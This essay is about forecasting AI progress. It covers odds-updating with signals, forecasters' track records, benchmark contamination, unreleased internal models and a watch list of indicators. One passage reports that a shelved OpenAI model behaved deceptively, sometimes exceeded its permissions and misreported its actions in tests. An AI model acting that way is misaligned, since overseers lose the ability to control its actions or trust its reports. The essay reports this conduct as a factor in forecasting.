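Suppose the fast path has a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a signal has a 60 percent chance of appearing by a deadline on the fast path and 20 percent on the slow path. The signal is three times as likely on the fast path, so seeing it changes the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent.

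| Observation | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| First signal appears | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Second signal also appears, but depends entirely on the first | 3 × 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The same second signal, wrongly counted as independent | 3 × 3 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Second signal appears and depends partly on the first | 3 × 1.2 | 3.6 to 9 | 29% |
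| First signal has not appeared by the deadline | 0.5 | 0.5 to 9 | 5% |

It's easy to count the same evidence twice when forecasting AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to calculate when an automated coder would arrive. A forecaster who becomes more confident because METR's horizons rose, and then again because AI Futures Project moved its date earlier, is partly double counting. Newspaper reports of a METR study also add no evidence beyond the study itself.

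When two signals are partly dependent, the forecaster should ask how likely the second was on each path once the first had appeared. In the table, that chance is 90 percent on the fast path and 75 percent on the slow path, so the second signal's multiplier is only 1.2.

A missing signal is evidence too. If the first signal doesn't appear by the deadline, the multiplier on the odds is 40 percent divided by 80 percent, or 0.5. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) made a similar revision based on progress in 2025. It lowered the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from around 25 percent to about 15 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 0.53.

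A yearly review is often enough for brain scanning, because large projects take years. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow for AI if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s. A quarterly review suits AI better, with an extra review when a signal crosses its threshold.

### How well forecasters have done

The forecasting record is best for benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's predictions with what happened by the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited the participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X.

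| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, where 1 is the human baseline | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
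| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too high on a third and too low on two others. They did worse on revenue and public concern. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year doesn't show whose long-range forecast is right.

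LEAP's panelists have been too cautious about benchmarks. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a difficult programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this score meant five problems solved out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three. The forecast was still too low, but such a small test exaggerates the jump in ability.

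In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. METR published a value of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, close to the average since 2019. Extending the recent trend of one doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours.

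AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, made more ambitious predictions. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | Progress compared with AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% by mid-2025; the scenario had 85% |
| 80 percent time horizon | 1.04 times the pace of a corrected trajectory, 0.66 times that of the one first published |
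| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $20 billion; the scenario had $18 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | Reached $500 billion in October; the scenario had June |
| Effect of AI on the speed of AI software research | Behind |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace |

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Averages across categories range from 58 to 66 percent, but the median of the individual predictions is 84 percent. AI Futures Project prefers the category averages because seven of its 15 predictions concern computing power. That choice is reasonable, but the group was grading its own scenario and chose the method after the results were known.

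Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his AGI estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. In early 2026, he moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had changed its tasks and tested newer models. The group's next update moved its dates slightly earlier again. These revisions are large enough that a forecast of a particular year should be given little weight.

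Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have mostly moved earlier on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates for AGI, defined by specific abilities, have gone from about 50 years away to about five. This shift doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, because nobody has built AGI yet. But if forecasters can predict that their next revision will probably be to an earlier date, they should move their estimate earlier now.

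Metaculus does have a track record on narrower questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 questions about AI that had clear answers by June 2023. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of relevant publications.

Bold individual predictions, by contrast, have often overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* graded Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and another forecaster's 60 percent chance that an AI system would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. Neither prediction came true, although AI's uneven abilities make Musk's harder to grade.

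These records favour extrapolation for a well-defined series over about a year. An expert who expects the series to slow down should name the cause and say when its effect would become visible. The records don't support extrapolating from benchmark scores to jobs, because forecasters who predicted test scores well were still off by half on revenue. To forecast paid work, a forecaster should extend the trend in paid work itself, even if that series is short.

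### Failures that can affect every signal

A developer can train a system for a test until its score no longer reflects what it can do elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in a well-known benchmark 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Meta also submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard but released a different version. Some of the 421 forecasters expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies work to improve them.

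The remedy is to keep the test tasks private, replace them regularly and publish the difference between public and private scores. If a system's public score rises from 60 to 80 percent while its score on new private tasks stays at 55 percent, the forecast shouldn't change.

Changes to a test can also look like progress. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's time horizons found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent, although no AI system had changed. A test's operator should therefore run several systems on both the old and new versions. If the two versions give different growth rates, as METR's did in January 2026, a single conversion factor can't make the old and new results comparable. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a suite adds longer tasks. An event definition should also specify the test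 version it uses.

Public tests miss models that companies use internally but haven't released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic and estimates that by October 2026 its models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7 times, and METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models. The blogger Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one large jump could still explain the progress in public models alone, but that the internal models make a lasting acceleration hard to deny.

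METR attributes about 80 percent of the extra speed to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times, AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. In AI 2027, AI speeds up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The two measures aren't identical, but on this estimate, progress in October was much closer to the scenario than AI Futures Project's grades for 2025 suggested.

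To cover unreleased models, companies should let an outside evaluator test their strongest internal model on a fixed schedule and publish its score, without naming the model if necessary. The series should date each score to when staff first had the model. Otherwise, a company that shortened the delay before release would appear to have sped up its research.

Companies may also hold back a finished model for safety reasons. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes acted beyond its permissions, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose its actions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a chart of public releases would leave out GPT-6.1.

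The shelved model was meant to do complex work with less human help, which could be a sign of growing competence. But few employers would trust a worker who exceeds instructions and misreports the result, so the model also suggests that users may take longer to accept such systems. Forecasters should keep separate dates for when a system first shows an ability and when customers can use it. Companies could report each held-back model to an independent register within 30 days, giving its test scores and the reason for the delay.

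### The watch list

The thresholds in the table are starting points for a forecaster to adjust before the next results arrive. The last three signals are negative, so crossing their thresholds should lower a forecast. The final column gives the estimated time between crossing a threshold and the event it concerns.

| Signal | Latest value | Threshold | Source | Check | Expected warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
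| Largest grant for mapping a mammal's brain | $19 million for a shared imaging observatory, the largest recent award | Raise: $100 million for a whole mouse brain | Research funders | Twice a year | Ten years or more |
| Cost per proofread mouse neuron | $500–$1,000, even for partial tracing | Raise: below $15 for the whole neuron | Audited project accounts | Yearly | Ten years or more |
| Brain activity predicted from wiring, scored against shuffled wiring | No standard score yet | Raise: 0.5 in a mouse | Published tests | Yearly | Possibly very little |
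| Cost of simulating one second of a human brain | About $11, estimated | Raise: below $1 | Published simulations | Yearly | 8–18 years |
| 95 percent time horizon on private, real jobs | Not yet measured; METR's tasks imply 30–50 minutes | Raise: eight hours in three occupations | Independent tester | Quarterly | About nine months |
| Freelance projects that clients would accept | 2.5% in October 2025 | Raise: half the human rate | Remote Labor Index | Quarterly | Months |
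| Cost per accepted task | No regular series | Raise: below the human cost in three occupations for two quarters | Independent tester | Quarterly | Months |
| Speed of AI progress compared with March 2024–October 2025 | About 2 times at Anthropic | Raise: above 3 times at two companies | METR's company reviews | Twice a year | A year or less |
| Expert hours needed to transfer each new job | No regular series | Raise: under 40 hours for three jobs chosen at random | Independent tester | Twice a year | One to two years |
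| Unfamiliar sites where one robot policy works | No independent test | Raise: 19 of 20 | Independent tester | Twice a year | Several years |
| 80 percent time horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | About 16 minutes in October 2026 | Lower: below 30 minutes in October 2027 | OpenAI; Naam | Quarterly | A year or more of extra time |
| Growth in capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold in a year | Lower: below 2-fold a year | Epoch AI | Quarterly | Up to two years |
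| Shortfall in young workers' jobs in exposed occupations | 19% in June 2026 | Lower: halves while AI use keeps rising | ADP payroll data | Quarterly | None; it follows the change |

Some of the warning times come from simple extrapolation. If time horizons double every four months, AI systems would go from reliably doing eight-hour jobs to reliably doing 40-hour jobs in about nine months. A brain-second at $1 would still cost about 72 times as much as a second of work by a person paid $50 an hour. Closing that gap would take about eight years at the rate arithmetic speed has grown, or 18 years at the rate memory bandwidth has grown. The warning times for skill transfer and robots are rougher guesses, because those signals have no past data to extrapolate from.

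A negative signal should lower only the forecasts it concerns. Slower growth in computing capacity would mean fewer copies could run, but it wouldn't show that AI had stopped improving. If young workers' employment recovered, employers would probably be replacing fewer beginners than the 19 percent figure suggests, but forecasts for brain emulation should change little.

The rows on time horizons, accepted projects and cost per accepted task each partly measure whether AI can finish work properly. If all three cross their thresholds in the same quarter, the forecaster should estimate one multiplier for the group instead of multiplying three separate ones.

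### Replacing what companies choose to disclose

Forecasters can follow research grants, brain maps and payroll data without help from AI companies. They depend on the companies for success rates on internal tasks, the speed of AI research and the share of chips used for paid work. The developer that transfers a system to a new job would also have to report how many hours of expert time it took.

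Surveys of employees are a poor way to measure how much AI speeds up work. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

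Audits can give the public better evidence if the auditor controls what it publishes. From August to October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's training data records, computing use, staff and results from unreleased models. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement. A better contract would guarantee publication of a few agreed figures with their uncertainty, such as the best internal score and the success rate on a fixed set of tasks. A second auditor could check the confidential evidence, and the company could publish that evidence once it would no longer help competitors.

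Official statistics could cover work outside the AI companies. Statistical agencies already ask firms whether they use AI. They could also ask how many hours of work firms have moved from employees or freelancers to software in the past year, and how many hours people spend checking the results. Tax and payroll records would show whether the same firms then hired fewer people. To track computing capacity, regulators could require large data centres to report their power use and the share of their chips running paid work. These figures would arrive later than company announcements, but they would include firms that have no reason to publicise their use of AI.
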